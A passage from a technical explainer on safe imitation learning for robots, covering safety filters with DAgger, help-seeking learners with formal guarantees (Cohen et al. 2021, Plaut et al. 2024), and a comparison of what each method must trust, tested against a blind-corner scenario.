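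The protection depends on the numbers in the formula being accurate. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs almost 3.5 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 1.2 metres per second. The sensors also have to detect the obstacle. A lidar may miss a glass door, and one that scans horizontally above the floor will not detect a step down. A filter that treats unseen space as empty will let the robot take a blind corner at full speed. The filter also needs a safe command to substitute. A wheeled robot can usually brake, but a drone will fall if it stops its motors in flight.

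Engineers who use a filter with DAgger must decide which command to record when the filter intervenes. If they record the expert's "full speed", the learner keeps commanding full speed and depends on the filter to slow it down. Recording the filter's lower speed teaches the learner to slow down for itself, but also teaches it any mistakes in the filter. The filter also limits the data, because it keeps the robot out of the places where it would learn to recover.

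### Asking for help, with a guarantee

The gates described earlier make a learner ask for help whenever it is unsure, but they come with no proof that this is safe. Two theoretical papers offer such proofs, under strong assumptions.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop the assumption that the robot can start again after a failure. Their learner keeps a list of possible models of the expert, each with a weight that rises when the model predicts the expert's choices well. It takes seriously only the models with enough weight, as set by a number α. For each action, it then finds the lowest probability that any of those models gives to the expert's choosing it:

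P(learner takes a) = min over serious models π′ of π′(a)

These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the expert with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives the expert a 0.7 probability of turning left and 0.3 of turning right, and another gives 0.5 to each. The learner turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If one model gives left a probability of 1 and another gives right a probability of 1, the learner always asks.

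As long as the true model is among the serious ones, the learner's own chance of taking an action cannot exceed the expert's. It will never choose an action by itself that the expert would never take. Let w be the weight the true model has at the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the serious ones for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that requests for help become rare, because the cubes of the request probabilities, summed over all time, come to no more than

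|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions. Their main theorem is that an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the expert in control throughout stays unlikely with the learner in control.

The bounds are very loose. With five actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays on the list with 99 per cent probability, but the limit on requests for help is about 10¹⁶. The corridor robot could ask for help at every decision for 38 million years without exceeding it. For a 400-decision trip, the main theorem is informative only about events that the expert would cause with a probability below roughly 10 to the power of minus 5 million. The algorithm can do far better than these bounds guarantee. In a made-up example about recommending restaurants to fussy clients, with about half a million possible models, it asked for help an average of 487 times over about 12,000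 recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The guarantee holds only if the expert's policy is on the learner's list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic, and if engineers set α well below a weight they do not know. The expert must also answer every request. The main theorem further assumes that the expert and the surroundings behave the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. Automation complacency breaks that assumption, because a supervisor whom the robot has not called for an hour may respond worse than one it calls every minute.

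Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study mistakes that nobody can undo. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at decision t, the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A robot with a 99.99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision has a 96 per cent chance of getting through a 400-decision trip safely, but only a 2 per cent chance of getting through 100 such trips. The total risk therefore has to go to zero, and a low average risk is not enough. Plaut and colleagues measure the learner by its regret, which is the expert's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's.

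Both of their main results assume *local generalisation*, meaning that the expert's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, π*(x)) − μ(x, π*(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are two situations and L is a constant.

They first prove that this assumption is not enough by itself. If the expert's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then for any learner that asks for help in a shrinking share of decisions, there are cases in which its regret approaches 1. Even with an expert who is always safe, such a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own right answer, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. The learner can ask about only a few sections and must guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but over a long run the risks add up to near certainty.

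The positive result also requires the expert's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn, by standard measures of complexity. The algorithm mostly follows policies that have matched the expert so far. It asks for help at random from time to time, and also before taking any action that the expert has not already recommended in a similar enough situation. Following well-matched policies keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one, because the learner acts alone only near a situation where the expert chose the same action.

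If n numbers describe each situation, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. The table gives these values for a million decisions.

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret | Share of decisions that need help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the result has little practical use unless the robot has a much more compact description of its surroundings.

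Plaut and colleagues allow the expert to be imperfect, but regret compares the learner only with that expert. If the expert would eventually cause a catastrophe, the learner can cause one too and still have zero regret. They argue that a high-stakes application should have an expert who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the application. Their comparison also puts the expert in the same situations as the learner, so it does not penalize the learner for drifting into situations the expert would have avoided. They left open whether a similar guarantee is possible for a learner whose actions, like a navigation robot's, can permanently change what it faces next.

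### What each method has to trust

| Method | What it relies on besides, or instead of, the exact command | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| AggreVaTe | The cost of what follows | The costs, and the assumption that the learner could finish the trip as the expert would |
| Observational Imitation Learning, MAMBA | A score or value estimate for each expert | The reward, and at least one good expert in each place |
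| CLIC | A range around the correction | The range must include a good command |
| RLIF | The timing of interventions | The supervisor's judgement and attention |
| ConformalDAgger | The expert's latest behaviour | The new behaviour must be no worse than the old |
| Safety filter | A model of the robot and its surroundings | The model, the sensors and a safe fallback |
| Help-seeking learners | The expert's answers to the learner's questions | A safe expert whose policy fits the learner's assumptions |

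The blind corner is a useful test of these methods if the planner works from a fixed floor plan and labels every corner "full speed". ConformalDAgger's interval would stay narrow because the learner and the planner agree. A help-seeking learner that asked the planner would get the answer "full speed", and choosing among five such planners would not help. A supervisor using CLIC or RLIF would have no reason to step in until the person came into view.

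AggreVaTe would have trouble even in a simulator that penalized collisions. It would test slowing down for a tenth of a second and then let the planner finish the trip. The planner would speed up again and hit the person anyway, so slowing down would appear to have almost no benefit. Reinforcement learning could learn to stay slow all the way around the corner, provided that the simulator put people behind enough corners and the reward penalized hitting them. A safety filter would slow the robot without any training if its model assumed that someone might be standing just out of sight. Both approaches require an engineer to anticipate the hidden person.
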